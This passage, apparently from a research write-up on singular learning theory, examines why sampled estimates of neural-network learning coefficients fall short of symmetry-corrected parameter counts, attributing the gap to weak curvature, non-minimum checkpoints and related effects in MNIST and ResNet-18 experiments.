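One can isolate this cause by changing the inputs and measuring the behavioral loss at the same weights. In the toy model, letting features occur together should raise the pentagon's coefficient from 7 to 8, because the two weights in the sixth column would then affect the function, while the sixth bias would remain free. In a larger network, the new inputs should match the overall scale of the old ones, because larger inputs increase the curvature and can raise the estimate on their own.

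### Weak curvature

The sampler undercounts directions with weak curvature, which could explain the whole gap in the MNIST row. If all 1,860,617 directions transverse to the orbit had a curvature of 0.00002, λ would be 930,308.5, but a perfect sampler with γ = 100 would return about 1,000. Real curvatures vary greatly, so this is only an illustration.

Weak curvature is especially likely in an accurate classifier. When the network gives the correct class probability p, the curvature of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), which is 2,500 times smaller at p = 0.9999 than at p = 0.5. Continued training can therefore lower the estimated learning coefficient just by making the predictions more confident.

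Shirodkar's seven-optimiser comparison provides evidence that curvature matters. For each layer, Shirodkar computed

½ Σᵢ hᵢ/(hᵢ + 0.1),

where the hᵢ are approximate eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix. This has the same form as the sampler's discount for weak curvature, with 0.1 in place of γ/(nβ). Its rank correlation with the sampled estimates was 0.82 for the feed-forward layers and 0.79 for the attention layers, whereas a bare rank gave only 0.29. With just seven optimisers, these correlations are imprecise. The formula also did not reproduce the size of the estimates: for the network trained with SGD, it gave 65 for the feed-forward layer, compared with 756 from the sampler.

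Lau and colleagues found that, for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum gave lower estimates of λ and higher test accuracy. Symmetry cannot explain the differences, since the architecture did not change. The lower estimates could reflect additional exact degeneracy, but they could also reflect weak curvature. SGD at a high learning rate is unstable at sharp minima, so it tends to end where the curvature is lower, which would lower the estimate even if λ stayed the same.

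Varying γ can distinguish between the two explanations. In the example with equal curvatures, halving γ from 100 to 50 would double the estimate to about 2,000. If the network had 2,000 strongly curved directions and all the others were exactly flat, the estimate would stay near 1,000. The published chains of 400 steps are too short for this test, because halving γ would raise the estimate by only about 10% even with equal curvatures. About 6,000 steps at the same step size would be enough. Comparing the cross-entropy with a behavioral loss on the logits would also be useful, because the curvature of the behavioral loss doesn't shrink as the predictions become more confident.

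Furman and Lau accurately estimated learning coefficients for large deep linear networks, but those networks had strongly curved losses, so their results do not rule out such heavy discounting in the MNIST classifier.

### Checkpoints that are not minima

A nonzero loss gradient at the checkpoint also lowers the estimate. With the MNIST settings, a constant gradient of length 0.1 would lower it by up to about 540 by the end of the chain, which matters when the estimate is 1,000. But explaining the whole gap would require a gradient longer than 4, which is implausible so late in training.

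The problem may be more serious in another ResNet-18 experiment, in which Lau and colleagues varied the strength of weight decay and found lower estimates when it was stronger. They included the weight decay penalty in the training loss but not in the sampling loss, so the checkpoints were generally not minima of the sampling loss. In these runs, a gradient of length 1 would lower the estimate by about 1,000. Stronger weight decay usually leaves a larger gradient in the sampling loss, so this error could produce the reported trend even if λ did not change.

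Repeating the measurement with the behavioral loss would remove the slope. Adding the weight-decay penalty to the sampled loss would not be a good alternative, because the penalty changes λ.

### The case for the corrected count

In polynomial networks, λ usually equals half the symmetry-corrected parameter count. Graziani's results imply that, if an architecture has at least one good weight setting, this holds for every function it can represent, except for a set of zero volume. If the same were true of trained networks, the gap in the table would come from limited data and coarse tolerances, and it would close as both improved.

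The theorem is consistent with the low estimates. Graziani's statistical model includes observations of every coefficient of the polynomial, so no direction can be free merely because the inputs do not test it. The theorem also describes the limit as the tolerance goes to zero, where a direction of curvature 0.00002 counts as much as any other.

It does not carry over directly to ReLU networks, where degenerate weights can fill regions of positive volume. In the toy model's pentagon, for example, all three free parameters can vary within an open range. Training may also tend towards exceptional weights, since weight decay can set whole units to zero.

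Rank measurements give the best evidence that the corrected count is nearly right for a trained ReLU network, since in principle a rank counts weakly curved directions in full. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues measured the rank for the trained MNIST network of width 30 on Gaussian inputs. Their result gives a learning coefficient of about 12,385, which is 97% of half the corrected count, so special weights account for at most 3% of the count in that network. A network with layers of 1,024 units may have many more spare units, and nobody has published both a rank and a sampled estimate for the same checkpoint of that size.
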